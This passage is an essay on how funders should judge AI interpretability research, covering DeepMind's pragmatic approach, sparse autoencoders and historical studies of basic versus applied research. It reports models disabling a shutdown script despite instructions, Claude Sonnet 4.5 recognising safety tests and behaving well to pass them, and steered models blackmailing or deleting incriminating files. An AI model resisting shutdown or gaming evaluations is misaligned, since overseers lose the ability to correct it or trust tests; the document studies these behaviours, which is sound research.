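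Segerie later graded each claim in his post by how confident he still was in it. He remained more than 90% sure that interpretability had not become a good way to predict future systems, and that reverse-engineering had made little progress. He was now unsure whether auditing models for deception was "out of reach". Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features that people can often recognise, had worked much better than he expected. He also thought he had been wrong to fear that useful interpretability research would be too dangerous to publish. Other parts of the post are now out of date. In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability researchers rescued a safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the model had been recognising the tests and behaving well to pass them.

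The commenter who called the field's disappointments "entirely foreseeable" was Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott blamed those disappointments on a flawed assumption at the foundation of the field. DeepMind had already announced that it was giving the work lower priority, so the essay is weaker evidence of foresight than Hendrycks's decision in 2021 to leave interpretability off his list of open problems.

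Even if he was right in 2021, demanding a theory of impact would not have stopped anyone from funding interpretability, which had plenty of theories. A funder would have had to judge that one step most of those theories shared, from studying a model's parts to understanding the model, was unlikely to succeed.

### Concreteness and validation

Early in 2026, Orgad, Barez and colleagues proposed a gentler standard in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They argued that their field should judge interpretability work partly by what it enables people to do. They call work actionable if it helps someone make a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability.

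They measure this by concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely a researcher describes the action. A remark that the findings "could inform safety research" scores low, and exact instructions score high. Validation is how much evidence shows that the action helps. An untested idea scores low, and a systematic test with a meaningful outcome scores high. The test should compare the method with ordinary alternatives such as prompting or further training, because comparing interpretability methods only with one another is what they call "grading on a curve".

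This standard is not trivial to meet. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough. The share may well be higher in the whole field, since people chose to submit these papers to a workshop on that subject.

The standard is harder to apply to a proposal. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues suggested that certain layers of a language model work like a memory, storing information under keys. Orgad and colleagues, who include Geva, rate that work low on both measures. But other researchers later built on it to edit what a model had learned without retraining it, and Orgad's group rates their methods high on both. A funder who had applied the two measures in 2021 would have given Geva's work very low priority.

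The group accepts the point and calls exploratory work of this kind imperative. Its checklist for researchers starts with identifying a specific problem that the work aims "eventually" to solve. This is the weak demand again, and an applicant can meet it before starting. Validation has to wait for results, so at the start a funder can ask only for a plan to validate the work, as in Heilmeier's eighth question.

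### Five steps at 60%

A reviewer can also put numbers on a chain. Take a project to uncover hidden goals, and suppose that each step below has a 60% chance of success, given that the steps before it have succeeded:

1. The method finds goals that researchers have planted in test models.
2. It also finds goals that models have developed without anyone planting them.
3. It still works on much more capable models.
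4. Developers use it before they release a model.
5. They act on what it finds, and this prevents harm.

If a project depends on five independent steps, each with a 60% chance of working, the chance that all five work is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The project will probably fail even though each step is more likely than not to work. It may still deserve funding if success would be valuable enough.

The reviewer also learns where more work would help. Raising any one step from 60% to 90% lifts the total by half, to nearly 12%, so the best step to work on is the one that is cheapest to improve. For this project it might be the fourth, which depends on persuading developers, not on interpretability. A cheap early test of whether the method can find planted goals would also be valuable. If it can't, the funder can stop there, and if it can, the chance that the whole chain succeeds rises to 13%.

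The total is not very reliable. It would have been about 3% if the reviewer had put every step at 50%, and about 17% if the reviewer had put every step at 70%. It also falls as an applicant adds steps, so a careful applicant who lists ten can look worse than a vague one who lists two. Yudkowsky has called this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy, and one way to commit it is to forget that a project may succeed by some other route.

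Suppose that the results could also reduce risk by a second route, again with five steps at 60%. If the routes are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.92 × 0.92, or about 85%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 15%. The gain is smaller when they have steps in common:

| Routes to reduced risk | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| One route | 7.8% |
| Two routes with no step in common | 14.9% |
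| Two routes with the same last two steps | 13.9% |
| Two routes that differ only in the first step | 10.9% |

Most of the theories in Nanda's list of theories of impact for interpretability need researchers to become much better at understanding models. If researchers have only a 10% chance of managing that, the chance that any of these theories works is at most 10%, however many there are. If twenty theories were independent and each had an 8% chance, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one works. The number of uses an applicant can name therefore matters much less than whether they all depend on the same doubtful step.

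### Plausible stories

The main criticism of the whole approach is that people can tell a plausible story about almost any project. In *What just happened?* (August 2026), Ngo argues that the future could go in so many ways that a researcher can nearly always find one in which a favourite project helps. People who want to please an employer or to matter will tend to find one. He includes himself among them, and says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

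One of his examples is WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model that could browse the internet. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on it, argued that it could be regarded as alignment research. His argument, as Ngo roughly remembers it, was that models would be more honest if they could look things up. This persuaded several researchers who cared about safety to join. But WebGPT was also the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which a member of the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT, which did much to speed up the AI race, kept the question-and-answer format but dropped the browsing that was supposed to make models honest.

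Ngo is relying partly on memory and has the benefit of hindsight, but his criticism is hard to dismiss because a funder who rewards good stories will get more of them. His criticism also makes the strong demand less attractive, since a detailed end-state plan can be as much a rationalisation as a single sentence.

Nanda once questioned whether a research direction really needs "a careful backchained theory of change". In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue from late 2023, he wondered whether it is enough that the direction seems promising and the researcher will get some feedback from reality. Another participant, who was more sceptical of interpretability, agreed that the careful chain was unnecessary. But he was concerned about research that has neither a way to test the work against reality, ideally by showing that it is getting better at some task, nor a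 clear argument that it will eventually be useful.

This is a reasonable minimum, and it leaves plenty of room for curiosity. A written chain is also better than a feeling of promise because other people can check it and find it wrong. Segerie could grade his own claims because he had set them out one by one. Ngo similarly asks people to state the beliefs that a decision depends on, and then either to admit when events disprove them or to say publicly that their reasons have changed. Ngo thinks that if Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly discussed his intention that the company should not advance AI capabilities, others would have found it much easier to respond when it began to do so.

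Writing down a chain helps only if the applicant also says what would count against it. The claim "Researchers will find the planted goal without seeing the suspicious documents" could turn out to be false within weeks, whereas "This will improve our understanding of deception" is nearly impossible to refute. Even a chain that passes every test can leave out side effects, because applicants list the consequences they want. The obvious test of Schulman's reasoning was whether models that browse give more honest answers. WebGPT could have passed that test and still led to ChatGPT. To catch this side effect, a reviewer would have had to ask what else people might do with a model that was good at answering questions.

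## The case for fast empirical feedback

People who rely on fast feedback care less about how plausible a researcher's story is than about how soon a test could show it to be wrong. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind adopted this view after spending much of 2024 on work whose progress it now thinks it measured badly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team warns that researchers easily fool themselves and describes a method meant to prevent this. The team thinks long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, and that researchers make faster progress for the same effort when they can test each step. It would hold this view even if AGI were twenty years away.

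### From a distant goal to a test

A focused project starts from a theory of impact. Suppose developers will need to check whether future models are safe, and the checks will fail if the models can tell a test from real use. The team would then take four steps:

1. Choose a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal that would bring safe AGI closer. Here it is to stop models behaving differently during tests.
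2. Choose a proxy task that researchers can attempt on today's models. Here it is to find a model that behaves better when it notices a test, and to suppress that effect.
3. Try the simplest techniques first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Develop a new technique only if these fail.
4. Keep asking how success at the proxy task could come apart from the North Star, and change the task if it does.

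In the second step, the researchers ask whether success on the task would convince them that they were closer to the North Star. If not, they need a different task.

The team followed the third step when it investigated why some models resist being shut down. Models solving maths problems in a computer terminal learned that they would be shut down before finishing. They could prevent this by disabling a script, and some did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read the written reasoning of one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that it was confused about which instruction to prioritise. When the team added that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. The team stopped there, without looking inside the model. The explanation may not cover every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with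 the clearer instruction.

### Choosing the test after the discovery

Exploratory projects begin without a proxy task. The researchers pick a setting where they are likely to find something that matters, such as deception by a model already in public use. The DeepMind team excludes toy models and very small language models, because their quirks may not carry over to advanced systems. The researchers then follow their curiosity for a fixed period. The team aims for two weeks, which it calls aggressive, and suggests stopping every few days to ask what the big idea is. When the time is up, the researchers look for an objective test of their findings. If they cannot find one, they may extend the period once, but should then move on.

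Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin worked roughly this way when they studied reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering. They compared one, word by word, with the base model it was built from and found that the two mostly made similar predictions. The big differences came at the start of certain sentences, especially ones beginning with "Wait", where the model rechecks its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model continued fairly well. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at timing it. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model to trigger backtracking now and then. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

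Nobody planned the hybrid at the start. The team explicitly allows researchers to design a test to suit a discovery after they have made it, and the test can be as modest as correctly predicting how one change to a model will affect its behaviour. This removes much of the conflict with Ngo. A researcher who cannot name a use in advance can still work under the two-week rule, as long as the work soon yields something to test. Galileo would easily have met the rule, because he saw Jupiter's moons change position within about a week of first seeing them.

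Choosing the test late does tempt researchers to pick one that the discovery is bound to pass. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando found features inside a model that seemed to be active only when the model knew facts about the person or thing in the question. By adjusting these features, they could make the model invent answers to questions it would normally decline, or decline questions it could answer. The DeepMind team points out that researchers could disrupt a model's "I don't know" in many uninteresting ways, but it finds this result convincing because the search for the features made no reference to declining questions. A reviewer can ask of any late test whether the result could have come out otherwise, given how the researchers made the discovery.

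### Sparse autoencoders

The team's strongest evidence for its method is its own experience with sparse autoencoders, the technique that had worked much better than Segerie expected. At each word, a language model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers. Most concepts involve many of these numbers, and each number plays a part in many concepts, so nobody can simply read the list. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to untangle it. It learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each list *x* as a sum

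*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

where each *d* is a feature and nearly all of the *a*'s are zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the original list accurately from only a few features. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for something a person can recognise.

Two technical measures of an autoencoder are the error in the rebuilt list and the number of features used. Through much of 2024 the team designed autoencoders that did better on both. An error of zero would have been wonderful but was never realistic, and the team could not say what a somewhat smaller error meant for anything it wanted to do. Nanda said he did not think he had learned much in the first half of that year. Other researchers had the same problem. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, most studies scored autoencoders on technical measures, and relatively few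 rigorously compared them with standard alternatives.

The DeepMind team then tried a practical task, detecting prompts from users with harmful intentions (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025). The standard tool is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's state, using weights learned from labelled examples. The researchers expected a detector built from a few readable features to rely less on accidental patterns in the examples and so work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the test prompts disguised a harmful request in ways that did not appear in the training prompts. Others only looked harmful, for instance by asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

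The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe given only the rebuilt list also did significantly worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information needed for detection.

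Smith and colleagues found this disheartening but did not think one result justified changing direction. Other groups' disappointing results on detecting concepts, steering models and removing knowledge from them also swayed the team. One study they cited, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found no way to consistently improve ordinary detectors by adding autoencoders. It is not fully independent evidence, because three of its five authors also signed the DeepMind announcement.

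Autoencoders did help researchers find things they weren't looking for. In the harmful-intent project, researchers used them to discover that the harmful and harmless examples differed in trivial ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before comparing the detectors, which probably helped the linear probe. Nanda says autoencoders are good for generating hypotheses about an unfamiliar system but work less well than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want. The team gave autoencoder research lower priority but did not abandon it, and Google DeepMind (2025) released a new set of autoencoders for other researchers less than three weeks after the announcement.

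The episode is better evidence for choosing the right measure than for getting feedback quickly. Researchers could compute the technical scores quickly too, but in 2024 the team lacked a reason to believe that a better score meant a more useful tool.

### The model that recognised its tests

The other main case is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic's interpretability researchers rescued. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment in which testers gave the model 100 prompts that offered it a chance to misbehave in its own interest, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The model never misbehaved, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model for deception, could not rule out that such awareness partly explained the model's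 good results.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress the awareness. It recorded the model's internal state for a sentence about an AI undergoing testing and for another about an AI having a conversation with a user. Subtracting one state from the other gave a direction that roughly meant "this is a test", and the researchers pushed the model's state the opposite way at every word. They tried fourteen directions in all, four from pairs of prompts and ten from sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". Every one made the model mention tests less often, and some made it misbehave. The researchers ran the experiment on two other tests as well:

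| Test | Mentioned being tested | Misbehaved normally | Misbehaved with awareness suppressed (highest) | Older model, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances to act in its own interest | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

The 8% is the highest of fourteen results on the test where suppression had the largest effect, and most of the other directions gave between 0% and 5%. The DeepMind team cites it as the rate that the tests had failed to show. Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it was aware of being tested, but that it also seemed to be genuinely fairly well aligned.

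Even the smaller effects have a possible alternative explanation, which the DeepMind team admits in a footnote. The direction that means "this is a test" might also contain something related to good or bad behaviour. Suppressing it would then make the model misbehave even if the model would always have behaved well outside tests. Anthropic tried ten random directions to check whether any strong push would do the same, and none produced misbehaviour. That check does not address whether the direction mixes the two ideas. Anthropic thinks a mixture is unlikely, because the pairs of prompts do not mention good or bad conduct, but says it cannot definitively rule it out. In one example the model also deleted incriminating files without reasoning aloud as it usually does, so the push may have made it think less well.

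The DeepMind team also uses the case to argue for simple techniques, because the best direction came from a single pair of prompts. But when Anthropic repeated the experiment in longer, automated audits, an autoencoder feature was among the directions that increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. The harmful-intent experiment is therefore clearer evidence than this case that simple techniques can beat autoencoders.

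### Lindsey leaves the test until the end

Lindsey's account of how the work began fits the DeepMind method less well. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it started when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The model then blackmailed people more often in test scenarios, and the researchers knew they had found something. His team of five usually takes an interesting question and tries everything until it understands what is going on. He finds objective tests useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly before then, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

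In the Sonnet work, the researchers wanted to measure accurately how the model behaved when it did not suspect a test, so aiming for more misbehaviour would have spoiled the result. Aiming only to stop the model mentioning tests would not have been enough either. Several directions stopped those remarks completely without leading to any blackmail, so the researchers had to explore further.

Another of his projects, led by Christina Lu, began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", where "the Assistant" is the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's state that seemed to correspond to that character. They needed that direction before they could ask a testable question, such as whether holding the model to it would make the model harder to trick. A two-week limit with one two-week extension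 might have ended the project before they reached that point.

The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey can work with looser rules because he has good judgement about which leads to follow and is often one of the first people to look inside a new model, where interesting discoveries are easier to make. This seems right, but a funder cannot tell from his record how well his looser approach would work for other people, because his successes are well known and similar explorations that came to nothing are not.

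### Ambitious goals can have quick tests too

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues that the need for feedback is not a reason to give up on understanding models completely. Researchers can, for example, write an explanation of when a feature becomes active, use it to predict the feature's activity, and replace the real values in the model with the predictions. If the model works as well as before, the explanation was good. They can also test a claim that certain components produce a behaviour by disabling all the others. Gao's group recently did this by replacing each disabled component's activity with its average over the model's whole range of training text. Earlier work on the name-completion task used averages from similar sentences, which made the test easier to pass.

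Gao compares this with research on making AI more capable, which has progressed very quickly even though nobody has a precise definition of AGI. He also admits that researchers have little reason to adopt a stricter test, since it makes their results look less impressive, and he wants the field to give more credit for rigour. His long-term plan is to fully understand a model as small as GPT-1, then use what researchers learn to tackle GPT-2. Each step would have its own tests, although the benefit for safety might come only much later.

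The DeepMind team would still judge such work by practical tasks, because it learned so little from its own technical scores. But Gao's tests are closer to what the team asks for than the autoencoder scores were. Researchers disable most of a model and predict that it will still complete a sentence correctly, which is an objective test that an explanation can fail. Passing shows that the explanation is at least partly true, though not that anyone needs it. A funder can therefore use fast feedback to see whether ambitious work is making progress, but someone still has to judge whether complete understanding is worth having.

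*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that combining the two aims may go badly. Looking inside a model takes extra work. If researchers who do it must compete on a practical score with people who only write prompts, the projects that survive will be the ones that raised the score, whether or not anyone learned anything. The DeepMind team has partly answered this concern. When a project aims to understand something relevant to safety, the team asks for a successful prediction and considers comparisons with rival methods less important.

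### When the test stops tracking the goal

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that picks up only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test made up of such thoughts and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

The danger grows as researchers optimise more heavily against a test. Suppose a method's score is its real value plus its luck with the quirks of the test, and that across methods the two are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. On average, only half of the winning method's lead over the typical method is then real. The winner is still the best choice. But if researchers revise a method hundreds of times and keep whatever raises the score, they may mostly be fitting it to the quirks.

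The team's remedy is to attack its own tests regularly and replace the ones that no longer track the North Star. The hard part is noticing when a test has stopped tracking it. Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour had become poor measures once the model could recognise them, and the researchers had a clue only because Claude Sonnet 4.5 so often mentioned being tested. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more often than earlier models, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. If a future model recognised tests without mentioning them, researchers would have less warning.

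A time limit helps a little, because researchers who explore for two weeks and run one test at the end have little chance to tune their work to that test. But if a whole field uses the same proxy task for years, researchers can collectively learn its quirks even if everyone keeps to the two-week limit.

### Searching where the light is

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, offers a more basic objection in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). He begins with the joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He then imagines two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it really knows, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves to work on governance. Bob spends the same months on having AI systems debate each other. He produces some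 toy results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but they can hardly measure how much it helps humanity survive. Across a field, this selects for tractable problems whether or not they are the real bottleneck, even if nobody is foolish or dishonest. Wentworth concedes that the tractable problems could also be the right ones, so his model shows only that the popularity of Bob's work is no evidence that it matters. His claim that most of the field is working on the wrong problems needs separate arguments, and he mostly takes it as given.

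The two-week limit partly answers this objection. The DeepMind team wants researchers to drop an approach that isn't working, which leaves them free to try another on the same problem. Alice could make a dozen attempts in six months. But if they all failed, she would have no more to show a funder than before, and Bob would still look like the better bet.

The team's way of choosing problems exposes it to the same difficulty. Nanda keeps only the problems that matter for AGI going well, then those that suit interpretability researchers, and finally those that can be studied on today's models. The last filter removes problems that matter but cannot yet be studied. Where the available tests are very poor, the team usually advises waiting for more capable models. One example is detecting deception in systems that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which the team considers extremely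 important but too uncertain to study productively yet.

Waiting until a problem is easier to study can work. Researchers had discussed models that recognise tests for years, but the team says they saw little sign of them before 2025, when the problem suddenly became easy to study. One commenter on the DeepMind announcement defended the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp post, saying that people should look there first because they will find the keys faster if they are there. That is sensible if the search is short and people then move to the park, but Wentworth worries that nobody will fund them to do so. Waiting also fails if the first model that shows a problem clearly is the first that can do serious harm with it.

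### Rare successes

The DeepMind team raises the objection closest to Ngo's argument, which is that basic science may succeed less often but on a much larger scale, so strict time limits would mean missing those successes. The team answers that this "might be true" and that its members disagree about how much weight to give it. They agree that some researchers should ideally do undirected work, but they expect too many people to choose it anyway because researchers enjoy it. That expectation rests mostly on the team's impression of its colleagues. The team also admits that it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

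The time limit addresses one common failure, in which researchers drift for many months because nobody decides to stop. The team says people can treat it as a check-in and continue if they see signs of progress, and it allows longer periods for slow work such as designing new kinds of network. But the limit doesn't protect a great idea that shows no sign of progress for years. Darwin began his notebooks on evolution in 1837 and published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. He had plenty of smaller results to report along the way, and a sympathetic reviewer might have kept renewing his time, but only by judging that the larger idea was worth waiting for. The harm the limit does depends on how often good ideas look hopeless after two weeks, which the team does not estimate.

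### A year after the pivot

The short research updates the team published in 2026, after the announcement, give some idea of what the method produces. One of them, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, reported that most of the properties that matter for Gemini's safety seem to come from pretraining on large amounts of data and from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The team cautions that this may not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini. It had not expected the finding, and said it would affect its future safety work. The next update looked at filtering the example answers.

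The team also turned quickly to a new kind of system. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) followed a sprint on models that refine many words at once instead of writing them one after another. It reports, among other things, that DiffusionGemma can correct itself retroactively, and it measures how easily people can monitor the model.

These projects show that the team can change its plans when a result surprises it and can study new systems early. They do not compare the new method with the old one, so they cannot show that the team would have found less by continuing as before. The suppression of test awareness is closer to practical use, since Anthropic has applied the technique to at least one other model. Lindsey's team began that work out of curiosity about what would happen and chose its tests later.

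## Did planned or unplanned research produce the useful results?

Ngo thinks the people behind the greatest breakthroughs could not have named a use in advance. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research might succeed rarely but produce larger successes. Neither has counted cases, but others have tried to since the 1960s, mostly in weapons and medicine, where governments wanted to know whether to commission research for particular purposes or let scientists choose their own subjects.

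The early studies all traced backwards, from an invention to the research behind it. At the end the researchers could say what share of that research had been unplanned. As in the earlier example of 1,000 projects, a funder cannot compare success rates without also knowing how much of all research was unplanned. If *s* is the unplanned share of the research behind successes, and *f* is the unplanned share of all research, then

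success rate of unplanned research ÷ success rate of planned research = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*f* / (1 − *f*)]

The best-known backward study put *s* at 41%. Its meaning for a funder depends entirely on *f*:

| Unplanned share of all research (assumed) | Success rate of unplanned research, compared with planned |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 times as high |
| 41% | the same |
| 60% | less than half as high |

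Backward tracing cannot supply *f*. Forward tracing can, at least in principle, because it includes the failures.

### Twenty weapon systems

In the mid-1960s the US Defense Department studied what it was getting for its research money. The study, Project Hindsight, covered 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile, a transport aircraft and a night-vision scope. Teams of scientists and engineers compared each one with its predecessor, looked for science or technology that the older system lacked, and traced it to its origins. They found 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it.

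Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two of the 710 events, were undirected science, meaning research to expand knowledge with no assigned problem.

The teams counted only events after 1945, so they left out nearly all the physics the weapons relied on. In the final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), Isenson acknowledged that the study had not examined the role of basic science. He doubted that people who wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier could have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics. He also reported that basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. A study that looks back only about 20 years will miss most research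 that takes that long.

Counting events also gives a breakthrough such as the transistor the same weight as a minor improvement. And the count was incomplete. Each team had about three months, and Isenson thought a more thorough search might have found two or three times as many events.

The 0.3% figure is therefore weak evidence against undirected science. Some of the project's less famous findings are more useful to a funder. Scientific work on information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistor electronics mattered to many of the weapons. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what was holding design engineers back. Isenson concluded that knowing research was aimed at a specific application was not enough to predict whether anyone would use the results. He thought it might matter more whether scientists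 knew who needed their knowledge and engineers knew which scientists were working on their problem. Research of this kind fits Pasteur's cell in Stokes's table better than Bohr's or Edison's.

Planners were also bad at predicting what research they would need, even when they knew exactly what they wanted to build. The department began developing the Lance missile after being assured that the necessary science and technology already existed, but about 41% of the events behind Lance happened after development had started. For the Minuteman II missile, the figure was 60%. A clear goal helped people recognise which problems to solve, but did not let them list those problems at the start.

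The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering also looked at a sample of important contributions from outside the circle of recognised experts. Fairly often, a researcher's peers knew about the work but disagreed sharply about whether the approach was any good. The researcher then left the group, found another funder and succeeded. Isenson recommended that every field have several sources of money. His sample contained only successes, so it cannot show how many researchers left their peers and failed.

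### Five civilian innovations

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, had an obvious reason to want a second opinion. It commissioned a study called TRACES, which appeared in 1968 and followed five civilian innovations back as far as the 1850s:

- magnetic ferrites, which computers used for memory
- the video tape recorder
- the contraceptive pill
- the electron microscope
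- matrix isolation, a way of trapping short-lived molecules in frozen gas so that chemists can study them

The researchers identified 341 events and classed about 70% of them as "non-mission" research, which scientists had done for the sake of knowledge.

The timing of the research explains much of the difference from Hindsight. Non-mission research peaked between 20 and 30 years before the innovation, and about 90% of it was complete ten years before. Someone who looked only at the 20 years before the innovation would have missed the peak and seen a much larger share of targeted work.

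The choice of cases also affected the results. Hindsight looked at upgrades, and engineers can often improve a missile without any new physics. TRACES included the electron microscope and matrix isolation, which are tools that scientists made for research, so they naturally grew out of scientific curiosity. The labels differed too, because TRACES sorted events by motive, whereas Hindsight mainly divided them into science and technology. If a physicist had developed a new magnetic material out of pure interest, TRACES would have called the work non-mission research, but Hindsight could have called it technology.

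Looking further back did not necessarily make TRACES fairer, because a longer window nearly always includes more basic research. With no limit, every invention depends on Newton. This shows that engineers need basic knowledge, which hardly anyone denies, but not that a funder would do better to spend the next million dollars on adding to it, since engineers can use Newton's laws without paying for them again.

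### Ten advances in medicine

President Lyndon Johnson said in 1966 that a great deal of basic research had been done and it was time to "zero in on the targets". This alarmed two American medical researchers, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps. They wrote in *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery* (1974) that they thought Hindsight had influenced Congress so much because it was a study, while scientists had replied mainly with anecdotes. They had the same complaint about TRACES and other defences of basic research, whose authors had chosen the cases themselves.

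They therefore asked about 40 physicians to list the most important advances in heart and lung medicine since 1945, and another 40 to 50 specialists to vote on the list. The top ten included open-heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio.

For each advance, Comroe and Dripps asked what people had to learn before the next step was possible. Surgeons could not operate inside the heart until they had a machine to do the work of the heart and lungs. The surgeon John Gibbon spent 15 years on research to build one, then several more on engineering. His machine needed a drug to stop the blood in it from clotting. That drug, heparin, came from a basic study of how blood clots. Gibbon started in 1934, the year pure heparin became available, and Comroe and Dripps did not think this was a coincidence. Their history of the electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical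 activity, includes Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning in 1752.

They published their main results in 1976. They had identified 137 bodies of knowledge that the ten advances required, examined about 4,000 papers and selected 529 as key. In 41% of the key papers, the researchers had expressed no interest in treating or understanding a disease. They classed 62% of the research as basic, and this figure became better known.

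The 62% depends on an unusual definition. Comroe and Dripps called research basic if it tried to find the mechanism behind an observation, whatever the researcher hoped to do with the answer. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, reproduced the full breakdown:

| Type of research | Share |
|---|---|
| Basic, with no clinical aim | 37% |
| Basic, with a clinical aim | 25% |
| Other research with a clinical aim | 21% |
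| Developing equipment or techniques for clinical use | 11% |
| Developing equipment or techniques for research | 4% |
| Reviews | 2% |

If basic research means research with no use in view, its share is about 40%, not 62%, because most of the key papers came from people who were thinking about disease. Even the lower figure is uncertain. It could be too high because Comroe and Dripps ignored any speculation at the end of a paper, so a researcher who mentioned a possible treatment only in the closing paragraph counted as having no clinical aim. It could also be too low if researchers mentioned a disease only to please their funders.

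The share also varied widely between advances. It was 16% for preventing polio, where everyone knew what they were looking for, and 56% for new methods of diagnosis. A funder might learn more from this variation than from the average, since it suggests that the value of research without a clinical aim depends on the problem.

### An attempt to repeat the study

In 1987 Richard Smith, who later edited the *British Medical Journal*, called Comroe and Dripps's study unscientific. They had not explained how they chose the physicians, how many of those they asked had replied, or how they counted the votes. Basic research rose from 42% of British research councils' civil research spending in 1991/92 to 61% in 1998/99. Grant and colleagues did not attribute this rise to the study, but they noticed how often people cited it in support of basic research and decided to try repeating it.

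They chose the intensive care of newborn babies and surveyed doctors and nurses across Britain to find the leading advances, but they met two problems they could not solve. One was deciding what counted as essential knowledge. Doctors had known for years that giving steroids to women about to give birth prematurely might help the baby's lungs, but hospitals adopted the treatment widely only after statisticians had pooled the results of many trials. The method of pooling trials was therefore essential to the advance, and if such methods are included, it is hard to see where the tracing should stop. A stricter definition produced much the same path every time, from a basic discovery through animal studies and human trials to the clinic.

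The other problem was choosing the key papers in a way that someone else could repeat. Comroe and Dripps had asked outside reviewers to make their own selections. The reviewers picked an average of 8.4 papers per list, compared with 6.7 for Comroe and Dripps, and there is no record of how often they chose the same papers.

Grant's team concluded that the study, as reported, was "not repeatable, reliable or valid". The study's figures had helped persuade policy-makers around the world to pay for basic medical research, according to Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003). The figures still had defenders years later, as Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science”* (2010) shows.

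The team then tried another way of tracing backwards. It collected papers from 1995 to 1999 on five advances in newborn care, took the 5% of their references that they cited most often, and repeated this twice more with the references of those papers. It counted a paper as basic if it had appeared in a journal that mostly published basic research. This gave much lower figures than the original study:

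| Advance | Newest papers | One step back | Two steps back | Three steps back | Three steps back, leaving out unclassified papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial lung surfactant | 8% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 39% |
| Steroids before birth | 11% | 16% | 18% | 23% | 37% |
| Mechanical ventilation | 10% | 9% | 18% | 18% | 28% |
| Intravenous feeding | 2% | 5% | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| Ultrasound | 3% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 3% |

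Grant's team reported a range of 2% to 21%, although its own data give 23% for steroids. The team had no classification for more than a third of the papers, but counted them in the total as if none were basic. The last column leaves these papers out, which nearly doubles the figure for surfactant and raises the figure for steroids by more than half. This could overstate the basic share if the unclassified papers were mostly clinical.

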